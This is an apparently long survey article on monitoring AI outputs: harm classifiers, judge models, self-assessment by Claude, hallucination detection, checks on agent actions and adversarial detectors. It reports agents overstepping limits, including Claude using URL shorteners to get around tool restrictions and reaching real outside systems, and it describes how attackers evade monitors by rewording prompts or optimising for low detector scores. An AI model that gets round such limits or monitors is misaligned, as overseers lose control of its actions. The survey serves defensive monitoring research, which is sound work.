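A response classifier works like the text classifiers that look for attack prompts, except that it reads the model's answer. Some versions, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, read the prompt alongside it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. The paper takes the highest score as the harmfulness of the response y:

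h(y) = max s_c(y), over all categories c.

A response that scores 0.1 for harassment and 0.8 for self-harm instructions has a harmfulness of 0.8, the higher of the two. A list of forbidden words would be a poor substitute for these scores, because an answer without profanity can still give detailed instructions for a crime.

Probes can classify responses too. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) trained probes on many open-weight models to separate safe from unsafe responses. The best probe averaged an F1 of 0.873 across several datasets. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 13% of unsafe responses, and about 13% of its flags would be wrong. The probes also score each token as the model writes it, so an operator could stop an answer partway through.

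The simplest check, a refusal detector, searches the response for phrases such as "I can't help with that", often only at the beginning, and treats any response without one as compliance. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in their review of attacks and defences, *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, that this measures the format of a response and not its content. A harmful answer that opens with a warning can pass as a refusal, while a harmless answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

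Harmless answers of that kind are common when an attack disguises a request so heavily that the model cannot follow it. Hong and colleagues tried 16 attacks on five open-weight models. In 20.3% of cases, the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the attacker's rewritten version. Some of these models had failed to decode text that the attack had reversed or turned into computer code, and they gave confused replies that were harmless but were not refusals.

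*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deliberately counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer leaves out the harmful details. By that standard, the model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. The remaining 11.1% may include harmless answers, so it is better read as an upper limit on how often Beam gave harmful ones.

A judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, can make finer distinctions, but its verdict depends on its instructions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions. The judge receives the question, the response and a list of rules, and must write an explanation before its verdict. Under one rule, it must count a response as harmful if someone could misuse the information, even if the response is educational or condemns the behaviour. A judge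 without that rule might well judge the same response harmless.

Some judges grade on a scale, which in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) runs from −3 to 3. A response with no harmful words can score −2 if it conveys something harmful in the context of the conversation. A bare refusal always scores 0, below a refusal that explains the danger, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model complied. *Safety Nudges* (2026) also has its judge name the type of harm, rate the risk and pick out the passages that support its diagnosis, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check.

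A judge model can also refuse to give a verdict. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B to classify responses from successful jailbreaks. It refused 33 out of 50 times, apparently because the text was harmful. An operator who treated a missing verdict as "safe" would have missed most of the harmful responses.

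### How much the verdict depends on the judge

Hong and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict changes with the context it receives. They used saved responses from Qwen3-8B to ABJAttack, a jailbreak that turns a harmful request into a description of a role. Four helper models had written the attack prompts. They graded the responses with the classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour. Given a description of a behaviour, the classifier judges whether a response exhibits it.

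The classifier evaluated each response twice, once with the full attack prompt as the description and once with the plain harmful request behind it. A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received only the response. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge labeled harmful.

| Helper model that wrote the attacks | HarmBench, with attack prompt | HarmBench, with plain request | GPT-4.1 mini, response only |
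|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The verdicts in each row are for the same responses, so a researcher could report a success rate of 94% or 10% for the attacks written by GPT-4o mini, depending on the column. Hong and colleagues suggest that the harmful wording of the attack prompt may influence the first verdict. The second may miss responses to a request that the attack has changed. The researchers did not have people label the responses, so the experiment cannot show which column is most accurate. The third column also comes from a different model, so only the gap between the first two isolates the effect of context.

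A monitor protecting a live chatbot could not use the option in the second column, because it has the attack prompt but not the plain request that the attacker started with. The practical choice is between a judge that reads the attack prompt and one that reads only the response.

The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about a defence. The RPO defence adds specially tuned safety text to prompts. It increased harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points according to the response-only judge, but decreased them by 2.0 points according to a refusal detector. The decrease measured with the HarmBench classifier was 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

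Monitors can also disagree when the text is broken. *SafeStart* (2026) studied a model made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and tried to save computing power by using two experts for each token instead of the usual eight. With two experts, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.3% to 31.6% according to Llama Guard 3, but by only 1.5 percentage points according to HarmBench's classifier. Llama Guard 3's label changed from safe to unsafe on 147 responses. Broken text explains part of the disagreement, since 67 of those responses were broken, but the other 80 were not visibly broken.

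### Models that assess their own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that uses the protected model itself as the judge. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction to the conversation after each of Claude's responses, asking it to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records five things:

- whether the user may have asked for something harmful
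- the type of harm
- how high a priority the conversation should be for human reviewers
- whether Claude turned the request down
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

Recording whether a request was harmful separately from whether Claude refused it lets an operator distinguish attempts from outcomes. If Claude refused a harmful request, the attempt failed. If it did not refuse, the output may be compromised, although Claude could also have given a safe partial answer. An operator cannot assume that Claude refused a request because it was harmful, since models sometimes answer requests that they recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 did this in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than 50%. Both models date from early 2025 or before.

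Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. It only has to process the added instruction and generate a few more tokens. A separate judge would have to process the conversation from the beginning.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was another prompted model, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems and would not fall if both missed a harmful conversation. The 78% also covers harmful requests that Claude refused, so it is not the share of compromised outputs that self-assessment catches.

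Zhang and colleagues report that since Anthropic began using self-assessment in June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A second-hand account on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that Claude first learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then practised in simulations that rewarded accurate assessments. It also reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, recall on those subjects barely fell. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

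The system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to human reviewers. Anthropic does not use the assessments to block responses. 凤凰网 reports that real-time blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages triggered the block and try new wording.

Grouping flags also helps with false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful by the stronger classifier's standard. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them and, at a 1% false-positive rate, about 999 others, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. Several high-priority flags on one account in a day are much stronger evidence than a single flag, unless the user is someone like a security tester, whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers flags. Phoenix reports that Anthropic can list authorised tests in the instruction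 so that Claude does not flag them.

An attack that fools the model may also fool its self-assessment. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate classifier may understand less but has not been exposed to the persona or story that persuaded the main model to cooperate. This is a serious concern because recall on successful jailbreaks could be much lower than the overall 78%. The 54% success rate against real-time blocking does not resolve this, because attackers in that test also benefited from seeing what the system blocked. A direct test would measure recall only on conversations in which the jailbreak worked.

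### Wrong answers

An answer can be wrong without containing anything a harm classifier would detect. Researchers call a confident but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. If the monitor has no trusted source to check against, it can send the model the same question several times and compare the answers. They should agree if the model has the information it needs, but may vary if it doesn't.

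Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Ordinary entropy over the wording would be misleading, because "It opened in 1937" and "The opening was in 1937" are different sentences with the same meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model checks.
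3. For each group k, calculate its share of the answers, p_k.
4. Calculate H = −Σ p_k × log p_k.

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge ten times. Six answers give 1937 as the opening year, three give 1936 and one gives 1933. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

H ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when they all differ. Dividing H by this maximum gives a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

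The score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not whether a particular answer is true. If 1937 is correct and the user received that answer, a flag at 0.39 would be a false alarm. If the bridge opened in 1936 and the model said 1937 all ten times, the score would be 0 and the monitor would miss the error.

Models often repeat the same error when asked a question several times. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that monitors can detect the disagreement.

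Standard semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's sampled answers fall into one group, even if those answers are hallucinated. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across seven datasets and four models. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share with only one group of answers ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets, so it was often no better than guessing.

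The grouping method probably accounts for some of these failures. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, without checking whether the answers implied each other. This could put two summaries together even if they differed in an important name or figure. A related score that uses the degree of similarity between answers, instead of sorting them into groups, raised AUROC on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75, so the answers varied more than their placement in a single group suggested.

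Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty even when the answers agree. If the model writes 1937 every time but gives it a token probability of only 0.4, the low probability is a warning. Pawar and colleagues combined the entropy of the most likely next tokens with how much the model's confidence varied between answers. The combined measure had a higher AUROC than standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets with GPT-5.4, ranging from 0.56 to 0.81.

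Despite the improvement, neither method is likely to detect errors that a model makes consistently and confidently. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56% of those with hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the typical question without one. The datasets also had at most 200 questions each, and the differences between the leading methods were often within the margin of error.

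Rewording the question catches some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become correct when someone rewords the question from those that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses that word for the errors that semantic entropy can detect. A monitor needs information from outside the model to detect errors that recur under every rewording.

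A monitor can check an answer against source documents. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) retrieves passages relevant to a question and compares the answer with them. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 89.5% of its answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence, compared with 82.0% for NeMo Guardrails, a competing system that used the same model. Accuracy improved less. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 65.5% to 69.0%. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, but an answer can also be faithful to a passage that is out of date or does not answer the question.

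Researchers can give a judge more information in a test because they know the correct answer. *MemTrapBench* (2026) places a false or unsafe premise in a model's context and gives the judge both the premise and the correct fact. The judge can then distinguish a response that merely hedges from one that the premise clearly shaped. Operators rarely have the correct fact for each live question, so this method is much more useful for evaluating a monitor than for running one.

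Some tasks have a result that a program can check directly. If a model writes a function to sort a list, the monitor can run the function on several lists and compare the results with the correct answers. If an agent says it has booked a meeting, the monitor can look for the meeting in the calendar. Such checks work even if the model is confident and repeats the same mistake every time. But they cover only what their designer thought to check. A test for the meeting would pass even if the agent had also deleted another appointment.

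### Finding jailbreaks from uncertainty and repeated answers

Rubenbauer and colleagues adapted a measure of hallucination to look for successful jailbreaks. Their method, SENTRY, is based on the idea that a safety-trained model should be confident when it answers an ordinary question or refuses a plainly harmful one. A successful jailbreak makes the model write something its training discouraged, so the model should be less certain in its choice of words.

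SENTRY looks at the first ten tokens of the response and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. To find a token's weight, it removes the token and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then scales the weights, r_i, so that they add up to 1. If the model gave token i a probability of p_i, the score is

score = Σ r_i × (−ln p_i).

In "First, pick the lock", removing "lock" changes the meaning more than removing "the", so "lock" gets more weight. If its weight is 0.5 and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, its surprisal is −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30, and it adds 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15 to the score. Rubenbauer and colleagues describe the measure as entropy, but the formula is a weighted average of surprisal.

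SENTRY is meant to detect attacks that the model answers. Its developers expected a refused attack to score low, like any other refusal, so SENTRY should raise fewer alarms about failed attacks than a monitor that reads the prompt. In their tests across several model families, harmless prompts, plainly harmful prompts and jailbreaks received clearly different scores, although the method had limitations with some models and against attackers who adapt to it.

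The style of the attacks might also explain the separation. Their example of a jailbreak mixes random colour names and numbers into the request and tells the model to answer as an evil villain. That could make the first few words of any response less predictable, even if the request were harmless. The harmless prompts did not have this formatting. Kale and Vishwanath found that probes for prompt injection could react to an attack's formatting. Their remedy of putting harmless requests in the same formatting and checking whether the score stays low would work here too.

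The same attack can fail once and succeed the next time, so another approach is to sample several responses and check each for harm. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled up to five responses per prompt from four small models and counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any response was harmful. Sampling more responses found more successful jailbreaks, and about three responses were enough to find most of those found with five.

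Three samples are not enough for rare failures. If each response has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response among k is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample independently has a 50% chance of showing the problem, the problem appears in at least one of three samples 87.5% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to about 3%. A strongly safety-trained model is closer to 1% for most prompts, so an operator would need many more samples to learn that it can fail.

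Sampling more responses also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one response in a set of three harmless ones about 6% of the time. Luo and Gowda used simple rules to label responses as refusals or harmful content, so some of the additional successes they found may be labelling errors.

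One detector, a text classifier that learned which words were typical of harmful responses, had trouble recognising harmful responses from unfamiliar models. When it was trained on responses from a small Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.95 on responses from a larger Qwen model but only 0.52 on responses from Gemma, a Google model.

Sampling several responses identifies answered requests, meaning harmful requests that the protected model complies with in at least one sampled response, even if the user received a refusal. The additional responses help an operator judge how vulnerable the model is, but only the response that the user saw shows whether that user received harmful instructions.

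### Actions the user did not ask for

A response from an agent can be accurate and polite while the agent does something the user never wanted. A task-alignment check compares each action with the user's request. Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards for agents, includes a check of this kind. The basic method has four steps:

1. Save the user's original request and any limits that the user or operator has set.
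2. When the agent proposes an action, give a judge model the request, the limits and the exact action, such as the address and contents of an e-mail.
3. Ask whether the action serves the request and whether the limits allow it.
4. Carry out the action, block it or ask the user, depending on the answer.

If a user asks for a summary of the day's mail and the agent tries to forward invoices to a stranger, the judge can flag the action without finding the prompt injection that caused it. It can also flag an unwanted action that no attacker caused. Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost its instruction to ask before acting when the software shortened the conversation. A judge reading the same shortened conversation would also have missed the instruction, so the monitor has to keep its own copy.

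Both questions in the third step are necessary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Claude also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Fetching a page or a dataset may serve the user's request, so a judge that considered only the request could approve these actions. In another case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Whether this was acceptable depends on what the user had authorised. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

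Requests often don't make clear what the user has permitted. "Tidy my inbox" might mean deleting old newsletters or only sorting them into folders. A judge has to guess, and another judge might guess differently. Asking the user resolves this, but an agent that asks about every action saves the user little work.

The judge also needs enough context to recognise legitimate actions, but some of that context can expose it to attack. If it reads the web pages and e-mails that the agent has read, an attacker can address instructions to the judge as well. Showing the judge only the request and the proposed action avoids most of that exposure. But when a user says "Do what my manager's e-mail asks", the judge cannot tell whether an action is correct without reading the e-mail.

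The timing of a check matters more for actions than for text. An operator can withhold a harmful answer before the user reads it, but Hong and colleagues point out that an output check cannot undo a tool action that has already happened. Checking each action before it runs can prevent damage but adds delay. A later search of the agent's logs can cover far more activity, although it can only find damage that has already occurred.

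Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage made the search possible because it took little compute, but Claude could not find any incident that it had discarded.

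A monitor that compared Claude's actions with its assigned task might have missed these incidents, because breaking into a computer was consistent with that kind of task. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To recognise the harm, a monitor had to check which computer Claude had reached.

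## Does an unusual or unstable input mean a wrong answer?

Many monitors rely on the assumption that models go wrong mainly on unfamiliar or unstable inputs. If that were true, a monitor could find most wrong answers without checking whether any answer is correct. Image classifiers are useful for testing this assumption because they assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels, which researchers can compare with the correct label.

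### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that differ from the model's training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a stand-in for what operators want, which is to catch the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

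where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect error monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects everything else.

OOD detection raises a false alarm when it flags an unfamiliar picture that the model labels correctly, and it misses an error when the model mislabels a familiar one. It's also unclear how different a picture must be from the training data to count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. The pictures at a factor of 2 look different from the training data, but the classifier still labels most of them correctly.

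The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly the pictures they knew were not from the familiar test set. In 18 tests where the unfamiliar pictures belonged to classes the model had no label for, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened, pixelated or attacked versions of familiar ones, and it flagged many pictures that the model had labelled correctly.

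Even the 93% overstates how well OOD detection finds wrong answers, because the model is bound to be wrong about a class it has no label for, and a perfect OOD detector catches all of those errors. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of familiar pictures. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar pictures, the detector would catch 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar and only 100 unfamiliar pictures, it would catch 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

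OOD tests are also a poor way to choose a monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of data and model. The Outside-the-Box monitor draws boundaries around the model's internal representations of its training data and flags anything outside them. It had the highest recall on errors but not on unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, and building them only from training examples that the model gets right. Building a simple version of Outside-the-Box this way raised its average recall from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

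Guérin also worked on a later test, which Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They compared three monitors:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.
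- An OOD monitor checks whether the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges are within the usual range for the training pictures.
- An error monitor checks whether the model's internal features resemble those from its correct detections.

The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

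| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Flagging pictures at random would give a precision of about 20%, so the operating-conditions and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The error monitor was nearly twice as good. Together, the monitors flagged 41% of all pictures and caught about half of the errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all pictures, but flagging the same number of pictures at random would have caught 8.2%.

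The error monitor did badly when Dario and colleagues degraded the pictures. With a small amount of random noise, the model's error rate rose to 31.9%. The error monitor caught only about an eighth of these errors, and only 25% of its flags were errors, which is worse than chance. The OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the pictures. Rejecting nearly everything could be right if noisy pictures are rare and a mistake could crash an aircraft, but the operator learns almost nothing about which answers are wrong.

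### Counting only attacks that succeed undetected

An attacker can make an image classifier choose the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person would barely notice. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, objected that researchers were measuring the success of these attacks separately from their detection. They proposed counting an attack as successful only if it both changes the classifier's prediction and escapes detection. For N attempted attacks and a detector that raises an alarm at scores of T or more, the joint success rate is

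J(T) = (attacks that change the prediction and score below T) / N.

A failed attack counts towards N but not the numerator, so a system gets credit for resisting attacks as well as detecting them.

The joint success rate cannot be calculated from separate success and detection rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, 20% succeeded and 18% got past the monitor. Multiplying these gives 3.6%, but the joint success rate was 10%, because the monitor missed successful attacks more often than failed ones. Multiplying would work only if success and detection were independent. An evaluation therefore has to record whether each attack changed the output and whether it triggered an alarm.

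A detector could reduce the joint success rate to zero by flagging everything, so Malinin and Gales report the rate at the threshold where it equals the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged. A joint success rate of 15% therefore means that the detector also wrongly flags 15% of ordinary pictures.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using the classifier's uncertainty as the detection score. Two attacks that refine the picture over several steps had joint success rates above 90% against a standard classifier, even though the attacker didn't try to avoid detection. The classifier was more certain about attacked pictures than ordinary ones, so using uncertainty to detect attacks worked worse than guessing. A Prior Network, a classifier that learns to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, did much better when it was also trained on attacked pictures, with the joint success rate against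 it peaking at 15%.

Malinin and Gales then designed attacks to change a model's label without changing its uncertainty. The attacks produced the intended label almost every time against the standard classifier, but only about 40% of the time against the Prior Network trained on attacks, and only after many more steps. They say the Prior Network still needs testing against stronger attacks of this kind.

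The joint success rate only covers attacks, so it excludes the 8% to 8.5% of ordinary test pictures that each network mislabelled. It also excludes alarms about attacks that fail, although these take up a reviewer's time. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed that someone can deliberately set off an attack detector while the classifier stays correct.

### Are attacked inputs unstable?

Some monitors alter an input and check for a large change in the model's response. This method relies on attacked inputs being fragile, but whether they are depends on the size of the alteration. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tested attacked pictures on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A small amount of random noise moved CLIP's internal representation of an attacked picture unusually little, which the paper calls "false stability". Attacked pictures became unusually sensitive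 only with more noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found the same switch from stable to unstable with other kinds of noise and with changes to a picture's colours and geometry.

A monitor that flags unstable pictures would therefore miss these attacks if it added too little noise, and one that flags unusually stable pictures would miss them if it added too much.

Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, looked for a sign of attack in how text classifiers respond to very small changes. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that describes how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. It usually amplifies changes in some directions more than in others. The condition number measures how uneven this is:

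κ = σ_max / σ_low,

where σ_max is the amplification in the most sensitive direction and σ_low is the amplification in one of the least sensitive. If a layer multiplies a change by 10 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, the condition number is 20. If it responds equally in every direction, the condition number is 1. But a low condition number doesn't mean that the layer is stable. A layer that multiplies every change by 100 also has a condition number of 1.

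*The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* exists in two versions with opposite results. The abstract reports lower condition numbers in the early layers for attacked text. The AUROC was 0.72 for TextFooler, 0.75 for DeepWordBug and 0.59 for PWWS, an attack that swaps in synonyms. The PWWS result was not statistically significant. The abstract suggests that attacks find smooth paths to a wrong label instead of exploiting unstable regions.

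In the slides for the same study, attacked text had higher condition numbers only in the final layer of a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The TextFooler attack raised the average from 20.2 to 38.5. In that layer, the AUROC was 0.91 for TextFooler, 0.85 for DeepWordBug and 0.86 for PWWS. In the earlier layers listed, it was between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing.

The slides are stronger evidence than the abstract. They cover 1,000 texts for each attack, whereas the abstract's p-value of 0.001 for an AUROC of 0.72 suggests only a few dozen. They also include a control in which Sapenov and Sapenov ran the same texts through BERT without fine-tuning. The final layer's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55, so the signal came from what the model had learned about classifying reviews, and not just from odd wording.

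Even if the early-layer result held up, it would only count against the idea that attacks exploit layers with a very uneven response. It would not contradict Tuck and Verma's finding in Guided Perturbation Sensitivity that masking a word shifts attacked text more than unattacked text. The condition number measures how unevenly a layer responds to tiny changes, while their finding is about the size of the response to a large one.

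Sapenov and Sapenov explain the final-layer signal by arguing that every successful attack must cross the boundary between two labels. If they are right, the signal could be closely related to success, since failed attacks don't cross the boundary. But a review can also be classified correctly when it lies close to the boundary, or mislabelled when it lies far from it. Measuring the condition number on failed attacks and ordinary mistakes would show whether it detects wrong answers or just borderline inputs.

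### Noticing a false premise without answering correctly

A chatbot can notice something wrong with a question and still give a wrong answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test of this, which used multiple-choice questions about recent BBC News stories with a fact slightly altered in each question. For example, one article gave a research group's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation instead. The options included 53%, which was wrong, and "Insufficient information to answer".

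Four chatbots with web search each answered 100 altered questions. On unaltered questions, their accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%.

| Chatbot | False premises noticed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok 4 must have answered at least 11 questions correctly without detecting the false premise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet must have detected it in at least 32 questions that it got wrong. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok often found the right information through search anyway, while Claude either failed to find it or chose a wrong option despite detecting the false premise.

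Unclear scoring complicates this explanation. Suzgun and colleagues say a correct response rejects the premise or recovers the true facts, but elsewhere they equate a correct answer with abstaining. If abstaining was the only way to be correct, Grok may have done well partly because it found no support for any other option. Claude would also have lost marks for explaining the mistake and then answering the question the user probably meant to ask.

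If an operator had treated a chatbot's noticing the premise as a warning that its answer was wrong, the warnings would have covered between 32 and 54 of Claude's 54 wrong answers, a recall of 59% to 100%. For Grok, the published totals are compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%. An operator would need to know how often each chatbot was wrong when it noticed the premise and how often when it didn't, and the published totals don't show this.

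Suzgun and colleagues point out that a warning can help a user even if the answer is wrong, because it shows that something is wrong with the question. But they looked for the warning in the chatbot's reasoning, so the user would benefit only if it also appeared in the reply. The false premises can come from users who misremember the news as well as from attackers, and a chatbot that repeats a user's mistake will make it more convincing.

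### When evading detection reduces the damage

Some attacks are hard to hide because the damage itself looks abnormal. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, studied robots controlled by world models, which predict a short stretch of the future before the robot acts. Their attacker makes small changes to the camera image to spoil the prediction. They measure the damage as

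corruption = 1 − cos(z_attacked, z_clean),

where z_clean is the model's internal representation of the future it predicts from the original image, and z_attacked is the one it predicts from the altered image. Corruption is 0 if the two point in the same direction.

The model produces a prediction by starting with noise and gradually removing it. The detector measures how much the model would still adjust a nearly finished prediction. A prediction that resembles the futures in the model's training data should need little adjustment, so a large adjustment suggests corruption.

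Chen and colleagues then let the attacker optimise for both damage and concealment by minimising

−corruption + λ × detector score.

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding detection. The table shows the results for LingBot-VA, one of the three systems studied. Clean predictions had a detector score of 0.369.

| λ | Detector score | AUROC | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.279 |
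| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.88 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.06 | 0.064 |

Corruption fell by 77%, from 0.279 to 0.064, as the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the damage. But the test covered just four tasks, and the third row suggests that an attacker can evade the detector and still do much of the damage. At λ = 2, the detector already scored the attacked predictions as more normal than clean ones, but more than half of the corruption remained. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch these attacks.

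Detection and damage are linked here because both depend on how far the prediction has moved from a natural-looking future. The attacker only needs the robot's prediction to be wrong, and most wrong predictions look unnatural. The link should weaken if the attacker wants a particular wrong prediction that looks natural. Chen and colleagues tried this and failed in all eight tests when the target was a different scene. When the target was the same scene with a different instruction, the attack fooled a check in all five tests on one image, compared with one in five for random noise.

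Many wrong answers from language models look natural in this way. An incorrect dose can appear in a sentence as fluent and ordinary as one with the correct dose, so a monitor that looks for abnormal text would be unlikely to flag it. Garbled text is more like the corrupted predictions, because it is both unusual and useless.

Even a badly corrupted prediction doesn't necessarily make a robot fail. With LingBot-VA, a robot completed 97.8% of its tasks without an attack and 96.6% when an attacker had heavily corrupted its predictions. New camera images kept arriving as it moved, so it could correct its mistakes. In another system, LaDi-WM, the robot used predictions to choose between possible actions. A much smaller change to the camera image cut its successes on one task from 11 out of 20 attempts to 1.

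The predictions used to choose between actions probably did not cause the failures. In a follow-up with a larger change to the image, Chen and colleagues used the attacked image only to compare the possible actions and a clean image to carry them out, and the robot succeeded 12 times out of 20. When they swapped the two images, it failed every time.

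## Does detecting a prompt injection show that the model obeyed it?

Tests of injection detectors usually don't record whether the model obeyed the injected instruction. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, counts an attack as successful if it gets past the detector, regardless of how the model then responds. A high score on such a test shows that a detector finds injections, but the model might have ignored all of them anyway.

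Two studies from 2026 gave the same injections to detectors and to models, and recorded which injections the models obeyed. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas) tested classifiers that read only text, while Gupta and Tembey tested methods that read the model's internal state.

### Do text classifiers catch the attacks that work?

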